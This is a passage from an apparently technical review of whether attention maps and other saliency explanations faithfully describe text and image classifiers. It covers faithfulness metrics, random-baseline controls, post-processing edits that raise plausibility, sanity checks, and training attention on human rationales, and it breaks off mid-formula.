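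Attention maps have had mixed results on these tests. Sen and colleagues found that attention over a bidirectional recurrent network matched human highlights fairly well, especially for words that annotators agreed were important. But Mohankumar and colleagues found that a large share of attention went to punctuation in several datasets. Sood and colleagues (2020) used eye tracking instead of highlights and found that human and machine attention were more alike on easier tasks.

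### The dispute of 2019

The argument about faithfulness began with recurrent classifiers that had a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace tested such models on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They ranked the words by attention, by gradients and by the effect of leaving out each word in turn, and found that the attention ranking correlated poorly with the other two.

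Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of each trained model. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights that emphasized entirely different words. Bibal and colleagues report that the predictions hardly changed, except in rare cases that depended on a few very informative words. By Jain and Wallace's argument, if a map highlighting "waste" and a map highlighting "the" both lead to the same negative prediction, neither map can be called the reason for it.

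Serrano and Smith tested the weights more directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They removed the most heavily weighted features from a model's calculation and checked whether its decision flipped. The decision flipped less often than when they removed the features that gradients ranked highest. Amini and Kosseim add in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* (2022) that Serrano and Smith found some correlation between attention and importance, but that the weights often failed to identify the features with the largest effect.

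Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so swapping in different weights creates a combination that no training has produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a whole new model to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. By this test, attention was less arbitrary than Jain and Wallace had found. They also did not think an explanation had to be unique, and called attention "an explanation, not the explanation".

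Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument assumes that similar predictions must have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter treated an explanation as specific to a particular trained model.

Amini and Kosseim later turned Wiegreffe and Pinter's test into a score:

score = difference in predictions / difference in attention weights

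They scaled both differences to run from 0 to 1 and capped the score at 1. A score near 0 means that the new model could make almost the same predictions with very different attention. They tested the score on artificial texts of 50 to 100 tokens, in which one word carried the sentiment and every other word was "something". The score was 0.82 with an encoder that processed each word separately and 0.03 with a recurrent encoder. On real film reviews, the scores were 0.38 and 0.08, respectively.

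The gap supports Hermann and colleagues' 2015 caution about context in the vectors. In Amini and Kosseim's example, a classifier that sorts texts into sports and fruit reads "football is life". A recurrent network can move the information from "football" into the vector for "is", and attention can then focus on "is" without any loss. Amini and Kosseim did not test a transformer. The score also fell as the number of informative words in the texts increased. With separate processing, it dropped from 0.82 for one sentiment word to 0.51 for two, and to almost 0 when every word carried the sentiment. The score therefore measures how easily attention could have been different, not whether a model's actual weights describe what it did.

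The comparison of rankings, which both sides had accepted, also turned out to be weak evidence. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, applied attention rollout and five other attribution methods to DistilBERT. Rollout's average rank correlations with the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. But the other methods mostly correlated no better with each other, unless one was built on another. On film reviews, for example, the correlation between two established methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, was only 0.07, lower than rollout's correlations with them (0.13 and 0.25).

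If established methods disagree this much, attention's disagreement with them cannot show that attention is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues suggested having people check whether explanations match their intuition about the task, which would test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

The task seems to matter too. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a recurrent classifier takes a single text as input, such as a review, its attention layer works much like a gate, and the attention weights do not explain the prediction. In translation and natural language inference, and in networks built on self-attention, such as transformers, changing the learned weights made performance significantly worse. This shows that those models need their weights, but not that an average of a hundred attention maps is a good explanation.

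### Removing words

Most later work tests a map by removing words from the text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) made two such measures standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on the words, and low sufficiency, because the words were nearly enough to produce it by themselves. Both measures can fall below zero if the altered text raises the probability of the original prediction. Researchers usually average over several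 cut-offs, and Tropeano and colleagues, for example, used the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

These measures have a well-known weakness, which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined. A text with words missing is unlike the texts the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may drop because it lost evidence it was using or because it handles broken sentences badly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which becomes "gorgeous seductive" when only the highlighted words remain.

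Comprehensiveness can therefore be high for any map if removing words does enough damage. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on explanations made of written reasoning steps, removing whole steps instead of words. In 44% of 120 settings, the comprehensiveness score disagreed with a comparison against random steps, and in 92% of those cases comprehensiveness was more favourable. One model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film-review sentences, but its highlighted steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

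Researchers have tried several remedies. Dhaini and colleagues use "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly blank out some of the entries in a word's vector instead of deleting the whole word. F-Fidelity trains the model further on damaged texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a different model from the one people use.

### When the strongest colour has the wrong sign

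Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the combined effect of a group of words, so they may not reveal a mistake about the most strongly coloured word, such as when that word counted against the prediction.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check for this error. It takes the token with the largest weight, x*, removes or masks it, and calculates the change in the model's confidence:

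ΔC = m(x) − m(x without x*)

The explanation fails if the weight and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so an attention map fails whenever removing the top token makes the model more confident. If removing "good" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.70 to 0.82, ΔC is −0.12 and the map has failed.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that weight and can be negative. To find out why this helped, they repeated the test with only the sign of the gradient and then with only its size. The table gives the share of texts that failed.

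| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% |

In more than a quarter of the texts, the word with the most attention worked against the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention weights always being positive, so that they can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. But the size of the gradient seems to matter at least as much. In their results, weights that reflected only this size were also all positive, yet they failed far less often, probably because multiplying by the size ranks a more influential word first.

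Maps that passed and maps that failed scored similarly on the existing measures, including comprehensiveness. Lower-ranked tokens usually had the right sign, so averaging hid errors at the top of the ranking. The text models in this experiment were recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, and the only transformers were models that answered questions about images. Raw attention also did badly on those transformers, with a failure rate of about 40% in one of them. Failures in the text models became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers.

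### Comparing a map with random words

To control for the damage that removing words does to a text, *ICE* compares keeping only the highlighted words with keeping an equal number of random words. If the highlighted words preserve the prediction better, the map must have identified something the model uses.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: short and long film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), e-SNLI, and news topics (AG News). Their attention maps are plain averages over all layers and heads, so the results apply directly to aggregated maps. They compared these with gradient maps. For each of 500 texts per dataset, they kept the top 20% of tokens and measured how much of the prediction survived:

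retention = (score with only the highlighted words − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

The score for an empty text measures any bias the model has without input. In the "gorgeous" example, the full text scores 0.78 and the empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The highlighted words have higher retention than 46 of them, a win rate of 92%.

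Basu and Chakraborty ran the test both by deleting the unhighlighted words and by replacing them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding any that would give away the label. With replacement, the example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", retention falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%, even though the map and the model are the same. Basu and Chakraborty call a map faithful if its win rate is above 60%, and worse than random if it is below 50%.

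The choice between deletion and replacement made a large difference to these win rates for attention in some settings and almost none in others.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 looks very faithful under deletion but worse than random under replacement. Replacement words from other sentence pairs may introduce contradictions, so the lower score is not necessarily the right one. On long reviews, attention usually scored higher under replacement, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves little that resembles a text. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching the test moved attention across the 55% threshold at which Basu and Chakraborty begin to see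 evidence of faithfulness. They recommend reporting both tests and treating any gap between the results as uncertainty.

Averaged attention does better here than the 2019 dispute might suggest. It exceeded 60% under deletion in 16 of the 28 combinations, and under both tests in 11. But random words are a weak baseline, because a random fifth of a review consists largely of words like "the" and "of". A simple rule that preferred content words might beat a random selection too.

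Some maps did not beat random words. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 settings (28 for attention and 28 for gradients) had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 were gradient maps. Many of these gradient maps gave their highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. The other four were attention maps, with win rates between 44.0% and 49.4%. Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals for other settings extend about 2 to 6 points in each direction, so at least some of these four may be no different from chance.

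The results also depend on the prompt, the way words are removed, and the model, none of which a heat map shows. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% depending on how the prompt was worded. On a smaller sample of the same reviews, attention won 59.8% of comparisons when Basu and Chakraborty deleted words, but only about 13% when they replaced words with placeholder tokens, which this kind of model handles badly. On French reviews, the win rate was 15.8% for GPT-2 and 80.8% for Llama 3.1.

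Averages over a dataset can hide how uncertain a single map is. In a separate test on BERT, attention did better than a random choice of words by a statistically significant margin in 33.2% of long film reviews, but in none of the texts from four other datasets. Basu and Chakraborty add that their method tests only whether the highlighted words affect the prediction, and that showing how the model uses them would require looking inside it.

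### Do plausible maps tend to be faithful?

Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI. For each text, they calculated the IoU between the map and the human rationale, and compared it with the map's win rate against random words. The correlations for attention were 0.016, 0.033 and 0.016, and those for gradients were equally close to zero. On this evidence, developers cannot rely on human highlights and skip the harder tests of faithfulness.

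Basu and Chakraborty caution that they could not rule out small correlations. With about 400 texts per model, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. Even a correlation that size would have little practical use, since it would account for only about 2% of the variation.

There are other reasons not to generalize from this result. It covers one task, and the instruction about repeated words makes e-SNLI an unusual standard for plausibility. In a separate check of prompts, GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI labels right, about the same as guessing among three labels, so there may have been little sensible reasoning for its maps to reflect. Both measures are also noisy for a single text, which weakens any correlation between them. The study is good evidence against using IoU as a substitute for a faithfulness test, but it cannot show that plausibility and faithfulness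 are unrelated in general.

Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, related methods that alter the input and do not use attention weights. The agreement between these explanations and human highlights stayed broadly stable, dropping modestly as more layers were removed. Faithfulness changed much more. On yes/no questions, removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered the average comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations from 0.282 to 0.112, while the model's accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%. Removing one layer from Llama-3 lowered comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, but with four layers removed it was 0.342.

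An explanation can therefore remain plausible to people while the model's reliance on the highlighted words changes. However, the evidence that plausibility stays stable is thin, because each of the four annotators marked only eight texts per dataset. Comprehensiveness also tends to fall when a model becomes less confident overall, and Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop.

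Comparisons between explanation methods also show that the most faithful method is not always the most plausible. When Dhaini and colleagues ranked eight methods, not including attention, on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall and SHAP had the best plausibility scores. For chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, found that several models' attention maps did not track which regions changed the answer when hidden.

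In some results, plausibility and faithfulness do go together. In four short reviews that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient map for Llama 3.1 highlighted words such as "a" or "uses" and ignored adjectives like "funny" and "heartfelt". These maps looked wrong, and they also did worse than every random set under both deletion and replacement. Basu and Chakraborty chose these reviews because the right verdict seemed obvious, so we can't tell from them how often the two properties coincide. But they do show that a map can look odd simply because it is unfaithful. If a model does rely on adjectives to judge reviews, a faithful map will highlight them and therefore look plausible too.

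According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues made attention weights both more faithful and more plausible by changing the model instead of editing its maps. Mohankumar and colleagues suspected that attention failed as an explanation because a recurrent network gives neighbouring words very similar vectors, so it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. They therefore trained the network to keep these vectors distinct.

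## Post-processing that makes a map look more human

Editing a finished map is much easier than changing the model behind it. A developer can delete, blend or rescale the map's scores before display without changing the model's outputs. Such post-processing works with any model and often raises plausibility scores. It can improve or reduce faithfulness, depending on whether the model fits the assumptions behind each edit.

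### Common operations and what they assume

The table shows how some common edits change the averaged attention map of the invented review "the sequel was slow." Without edits, the full stop ranks first.

| Operation | the | sequel | was | slow | . | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | |
| Drop punctuation and stop words | – | 0.26 | – | 0.24 | – | These tokens never matter |
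| Drop them, then rescale from 0 to 1 | – | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | – | Only the order and relative gaps matter |
| Average each token with its neighbours | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | Neighbours matter together |
| Add up the scores in each phrase | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 | The model treats phrases as units |
| Remove scores below 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Low weights are noise |

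Dropping special tokens, such as BERT's separator or the start token of a chat model, is the best-justified post-processing step. Readers cannot interpret these tokens, which are often attention sinks with little effect on the output, as in BERT. But dropping them also hides how much attention they received. If a sink receives 80% of the attention and the developer rescales the remaining 20% to the full colour range, the map looks as vivid as one in which the words received all the attention.

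Stop words are frequent words, such as "the", "of" and "was", that many text-processing programs ignore. Stop-word lists often include "not", "no" and "than", which can reverse or determine the meaning of a sentence. A standard stop-word filter would delete "than" from every map, but *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) describes the word as important for a task in which a model infers relationships from medical evidence, such as whether one treatment worked better than another.

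A stricter filter keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it deletes numbers. It needs a separate program, a part-of-speech tagger, to label each word's grammatical class. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes how BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The filter would delete the rating and leave the colour on words that hardly affected the prediction.

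Smoothing comes from image processing, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring words often have different roles. In the table, smoothing lifts "slow" above "sequel" only because "slow" is next to the full stop and receives some of the sink's weight. The order of the edits therefore matters. Filtering alone leaves "sequel" first, but smoothing before filtering puts "slow" first.

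Merging words into phrases makes highlights easier to read, but the result depends on where the phrases end. With the full stop on its own, "the sequel" ranks first with a weight of 0.36. If the program attaches the full stop to "was slow", that phrase gets 0.64 and ranks first instead. Readers also cannot tell which word in a phrase received the weight.

Thresholding removes the faint colours from a map. A threshold of 0.25 deletes "slow" and keeps "sequel", although their scores differ by only 0.02. Thresholding suits a model that relies on a few words, but it misrepresents one that adds up weak evidence from many.

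Rescaling is riskier after filtering. With only two words left, scaling from 0 to 1 gives "sequel" full colour and "slow" none. Dividing by the remaining total gives them 0.52 and 0.48, which look like shares of the whole decision even though half of the attention was on tokens that the developer deleted.

### Two edits to the "sequel" map

Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and annotators marked only "slow" as the reason. The developer highlights the highest-scoring word in the raw map, then again after removing stop words and punctuation, and again after also doubling the scores of adjectives, on the theory that adjectives express opinions.

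| Map | Top word | IoU with the human rationale | Probability without the top word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | full stop | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Stop words and punctuation removed | "sequel" | 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Adjective scores also doubled | "slow" | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The filter makes the map more faithful and leaves its IoU at 0. Doubling the adjectives' weights then raises IoU to its maximum but removes most of the gain in faithfulness. The classifier seems to rely mainly on "sequel", perhaps because most sequels in its training data had bad reviews. The filtered map would have alerted a developer to this quirk, but the final map gives no reason to look for it.

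A developer who judged the two edits only by how closely the maps matched human highlights would see no benefit from the first and a perfect result from the second, and would be wrong about faithfulness in both cases.

### What an edit can add

Let x be the text, a the raw attention map and g the editing rule. The edited map is then

a′ = g(a, x)

The model affects a′ only through a. If two models produce the same raw map for a text, they also get the same edited map, however differently they reached their outputs. Information theory has a general result for this situation, the data processing inequality:

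I(M; a′ | x) ≤ I(M; a | x)

I(M; a | x) is how much information the map carries about the model M for someone who already knows the text. Editing the map can preserve or reduce this information but cannot increase it. Anything new in the edited map comes from the text and the rule, and the rule usually reflects what people expect to matter in such a text. People expect "slow" to make a review negative, but not a full stop. In the example, the full stop does not make the classifier's prediction negative, but "slow" has little effect on it either.

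Post-processing can still increase faithfulness despite the inequality. Suppose a flawed method always ranks words in the reverse order of their influence. Reversing its rankings adds no information about the model but makes every map faithful. The edit works because the developer is right about how the maps relate to the model.

Dropping an attention sink can be justified in the same way, because researchers have changed the attention to sinks and measured the effect. The justification need not depend on people finding full stops uninformative. An edit can thus apply what researchers have already learned about a kind of model or map, but it cannot show how this model handled this text. Agreement with human highlights is no evidence that the belief behind the edit is correct.

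*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), a paper on turning heat maps into written sentences, makes a similar distinction. It uses "explainer-faithfulness" to mean that a sentence translates the map accurately. Whether the map describes the model is a separate question, which the translation cannot affect. A translation fails if it lists as important a word that does not occur in the text, or if it misstates whether a word counted for or against the output. Doubling the adjectives would fail a similar test for edits, because the raw map ranked "sequel" above "slow".

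### A uniform map as a control

Researchers can check how much of an attention map's plausibility comes from post-processing by applying the same steps to a map that gives every token the same score and comparing the results.

In the "sequel" example, each of the five tokens starts with a weight of 0.20. Removing stop words and punctuation leaves "sequel" and "slow" tied. Doubling adjectives gives "slow" 0.40, so it ranks first and IoU is 1. The edited attention map also had an IoU of 1, so that score is no evidence that attention contributed anything. Anyone with the editing code and some human rationales can run this control without access to the model.

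Shuffling the raw weights gives a second control that avoids most ties. If the five weights are assigned to the five tokens at random, "slow" ranks first after both edits in 70% of the possible arrangements. With the filter alone, it ranks first in 45% and ties with "sequel" in another 10%.

The same comparison can test a gain in faithfulness, although this requires running the model. After filtering, a random choice between "sequel" and "slow" has an average comprehensiveness of (0.35 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20, while the filtered attention map reached 0.35. Excluding the other tokens therefore accounts for 0.20 of the score, and attention's slight preference for "sequel" accounts for the other 0.15. That preference could easily be luck, because it comes from a single text and a gap of 0.02 between the weights.

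Applying the editing steps to a uniform map shows what they produce on their own, but not how they interact with faults in the raw map. For example, smoothing leaves a uniform map uniform, so this control would not reveal that smoothing moved weight from the full stop to "slow".

### Randomisation checks

The first published checks of this kind used images. A saliency map is the image version of a word heat map, with a score for every pixel or region. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the maps. A map that describes what the network has learned should change greatly. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from a popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, stayed the same even as the network lost everything it had learned.

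Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps that followed the shape of the object and could have been mistaken for sensible explanations.

One cause was a step that multiplies the gradient by the input image. On a black background, where pixel values are zero, the product is zero whatever the network does, so the shape of the object appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model or training data. They warned that people who interpret highlighted edges as an explanation risk confirmation bias.

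A part-of-speech filter does for text much what an edge detector does for images. Both find structure in the input that people consider meaningful, without using any information about the classifier.

Before post-processing, word maps seem to pass the randomisation check more easily than image maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomised the parameters of a BERT classifier for short film reviews and recalculated its maps with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. The new maps were unlike the originals as soon as the first layer had random parameters, with a median similarity close to zero. Image maps made with the version of the method that multiplies by the input kept the input's structure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that a token's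 score is a sum over many entries in its vector, so the positive and negative effects of this multiplication tend to cancel out.

Post-processing could undo this advantage. If a developer keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives, the maps of the trained and the randomised BERT will both highlight just those words and may look equally reasonable. The check should therefore use the edited maps that readers see.

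The randomisation check tests the whole process, including the raw map, and can reveal patterns that come from the model's design. For example, a left-to-right model with random parameters might spread its attention almost evenly, and column sums would then still be largest for the first tokens. The uniform control tests only the post-processing, but it takes almost no computation.

Passing either test is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation check to an image model, found little similarity between the maps from before and after the parameters were randomised, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the model's parameters, since a map that reverses the true order of importance would also change when the parameters do.

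### A heuristic that never consults the model

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, work that dates from 2021, compared attention with a simple rule for highlighting words. They trained a recurrent network on the e-SNLI sentence pairs and used attention to connect the two sentences. Their rule needs only the sentences, a list of stop words and ready-made word vectors:

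h(wᵢ) = σ(Σⱼ similarity(wᵢ, vⱼ))

Here wᵢ is a word in one sentence, and the sum runs over the words vⱼ of the other sentence, excluding stop words. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is high for words with related meanings. The function σ rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. In the pair "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" and "People are riding bikes", "bicycles" should score highly because its vector is close to that of "bikes".

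The rule matched the human highlights better than attention did. Nguyen and colleagues found that the network's attention went mostly to determiners, punctuation and similar tokens, while annotators preferred nouns, verbs and adjectives. The rule did better even though it gives the highest possible similarity to words repeated in both sentences, which annotators were told to ignore.

Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the rule's scores and the human highlights was only about 0.52, and it varied widely from one sentence pair to another. The rule would give the same scores for any classifier, including an untrained one. Its success means that a map can match human rationales better than real attention does without containing any information about the model.

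Nguyen and colleagues also mention a known bias in the sentence pairs. Words about animals and the outdoors are much more common when the first sentence implies the second, so a classifier can often guess the label from them. They point out that a map showing this reasoning would look implausible to anyone unaware of the bias.

### Filtering attention by part of speech

The same researchers then tried the filter directly, in a French paper, *Filtrage et régularisation pour améliorer la plausibilité des poids d'attention* (2022). They observed that nouns, verbs and adjectives made up 72% to 78% of the highlighted words in e-SNLI, and set the attention on all other words to zero. In one version they did this after training:

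edited weight = softmax(αᵢ + maskᵢ)

The mask is 0 for a kept word and minus infinity for a dropped one. Since e raised to minus infinity is 0, the dropped word gets no weight. The attention weights αᵢ have already been through a softmax, and the second one flattens them. In the "sequel" example, it would turn 0.26 and 0.24 into about 0.505 and 0.495. The ranking of the remaining words by weight does not change. In another version, Nguyen and colleagues applied the mask during training, before the first softmax, so the network learned to work with it.

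They measured plausibility with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a word the annotators marked scores higher than an unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5.

| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| The same score for every word | 0.500 |
| Attention | 0.648 |
| Word-similarity rule | 0.686 |
| Attention filtered after training | 0.717 |
| Attention filtered during training | 0.726 |

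Filtering after training increased the AUC by 0.069 and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, had no influence on the classification. The network's decisions and the reasons for them stayed the same. Filtering during training added only another 0.009 to the AUC and barely changed accuracy (79.6% compared with 80%).

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a gradient-based map. It was more plausible than the attention map before filtering, but the two were about equally plausible afterwards. Because the two maps are computed very differently, this convergence suggests that the filter accounts for much of their agreement with people.

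The constant map in the table would have been a good control if it had also been filtered. Annotators highlighted 18% of the words, and about 75% of those were nouns, verbs or adjectives. If these classes make up 40% to 50% of all the words in the sentences, a filtered constant map would have an AUC of about 0.71 at the low end of that range and 0.65 at the high end. The filter alone would then account for at least two thirds of filtered attention's lead over chance. The true figure depends on the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but the estimate makes filtered attention's AUC of 0.717 look much less impressive.

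The filter also has a built-in advantage, because its word classes come from analyzing the same kind of highlights used to evaluate it. That is reasonable for a project whose stated aim was plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the filtered maps describe the network better or worse than the raw ones.

### Edits that raised measured faithfulness

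Some edits do improve faithfulness scores without using new information about the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested saliency maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and training a new network on what was left. If the removed pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge filter.

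Hooker and colleagues then squared the scores in the finished maps, which lifted all three methods slightly above the random ranking. A large negative gradient, like a large positive one, indicates that the output is sensitive to a pixel, but ranking by the raw values puts such pixels last. Squaring moves them to the top, which is probably why it helped. The change was not based on what people expect to see in a picture. It would not help an attention map, because attention weights are never negative and squaring them keeps their order.

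A map that looks cleaner is not necessarily more faithful. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, and people often prefer the result because it seems less noisy. In tests by Hooker and colleagues, the averaged map was no more accurate than a single map and sometimes less accurate, even though running the model on each copy could in principle have added new information.

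Smoothing a map has helped in at least one experiment. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used the same remove-and-retrain test on small images. Its detailed maps scored slightly worse than the smoother maps from two other methods, and blurring the detailed maps closed the gap. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a new network can partly fill in scattered missing pixels, but not a missing patch. Blurring may have made the removal more effective without making the map a better description of the original network. Words are less redundant than pixels. For example, nobody can reliably fill in a missing "not" from the words around it.

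The largest gain came from merging scores. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) explained classifiers that distinguish real speech from computer-generated speech. They summed or averaged a recording's saliency scores within each phoneme (a single speech sound), then highlighted the whole of each top-scoring phoneme. For one speech generator, merging raised the faithfulness of integrated gradients, measured with the audio counterpart of comprehensiveness, from about 0.001 to 0.35.

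However, highlighting phonemes at random scored 0.27, so most of the improvement came from the shape of the highlights. The original maps had intermediate values, so removing the highlighted parts only made the sound quieter at those points and left traces that the classifier could still use. Removing whole phonemes fixed this problem with the measurement. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained to detect bursts of noise. The map clearly marked the burst, but its faithfulness score could still be very low because some of the noise remained.

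The remaining gain, from 0.27 to 0.35, suggests that the maps did identify useful phonemes. For another speech generator, the merged maps scored 0.10 and random phonemes 0.037, although merged maps from plain gradients scored only 0.015. These gains also depend partly on how the editing rule was chosen. Gupta and colleagues chose whether to add or average, and whether to keep or ignore negative signs, according to which gave more faithful results for each generator, so the model influenced the rule through the faithfulness scores.

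### Using human gaze to guide saliency maps

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds human expectations into saliency maps and then measures both plausibility and faithfulness. The eye-tracking data came from people who named or explained the object in a picture, and from people who searched driving scenes for vehicles. The method does more than edit a finished map, because it combines a network's gradients with its internal activations. But it also adjusts eight numbers, which control the smoothing and the treatment of positive and negative values, until the maps resemble the human gaze data.

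For image classification networks, the adjusted maps were more plausible but slightly less faithful in most cases. For object detection networks, plausibility and faithfulness both improved, except on one faithfulness measure for one of the two networks.

The gaze data help to explain the difference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the human gaze maps as explanations of the networks. The gaze maps were less faithful than ordinary saliency maps in classification but more faithful in most cases in detection, although the people knew nothing about how the networks worked. To detect a car, a person and a network must both find it, so human expectations are a good guide to what the network uses. When labelling a review, however, a classifier can use the rating or the word "sequel" while people look at the adjectives.

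Part of the improvement in detection may again come from the shape of the maps. Smoothing contributed the most, and for one network it raised the correlation with human gaze from 0.36 to 0.67 and the insertion score from 0.01 to 0.08. Insertion measures how quickly the network becomes confident as the highlighted areas are added to a blank image, and a broad patch is more likely than scattered dots to contain a whole car. A comparison with equally smooth patches in random places would show how much the shape matters.

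Results for individual images also only weakly support the idea that more human-looking maps are more faithful. Before the adjustments, the correlation between a map's similarity to human gaze and its insertion score was 0.09 for one detection network and 0.18 for the other. With deletion, which removes the highlighted areas instead, both correlations were close to zero. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found that insertion and deletion can contradict each other, and that networks trained to withstand noise produced more plausible maps but were not generally more explainable.

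## Training attention to match human highlights

Developers who want more convincing attention maps can also train the model to produce them. They reward the model during training for attending to the words people would highlight, then display the attention weights unaltered. Unlike post-processing, this changes the model's parameters, so it can change both the predictions and the reasons for them. Developers therefore have to measure faithfulness again after training, because earlier scores apply to a different model.

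The new scores may be higher or lower. Suppose a developer trains the classifier from the "sequel" example to attend to "slow". The classifier may learn to base its negative label on "slow", which would make the map both plausible and faithful. But a recurrent classifier can instead copy information about "sequel" into the vector for "slow". Its attention then moves to "slow" and produces the same heat map, even though the label still depends on "sequel".

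### Adding attention to the loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong the predictions are. To influence attention, developers add a second term:

loss = classification loss + λ × attention term

The constant λ sets how much the attention term counts. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues compared three attention terms with values of λ between 0 and 0.1 in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025, work dating from 2023). Their classifiers were recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

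The simplest of these terms penalizes attention that is spread over many words, as measured by entropy:

entropy = −Σᵢ αᵢ log_L(αᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight of word i, and L is the number of words. Entropy is 1 if every word has the same weight and 0 if one word has all of it. The averaged "sequel" map has an entropy of 0.94, so it is almost flat. The entropy term makes attention sparser without using information about which words people prefer.

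Another term compares attention with human rationales. Attention weights must sum to 1, so they cannot all be high when annotators mark several words, and Nguyen and colleagues found that training the weights directly did not work. Instead, they took the scores from before the softmax and turned each one separately into a number βᵢ between 0 and 1. Training then increases the overlap with the human highlights:

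overlap = Σᵢ βᵢrᵢ / (Σᵢ βᵢ + Σᵢ rᵢ − Σᵢ βᵢrᵢ)

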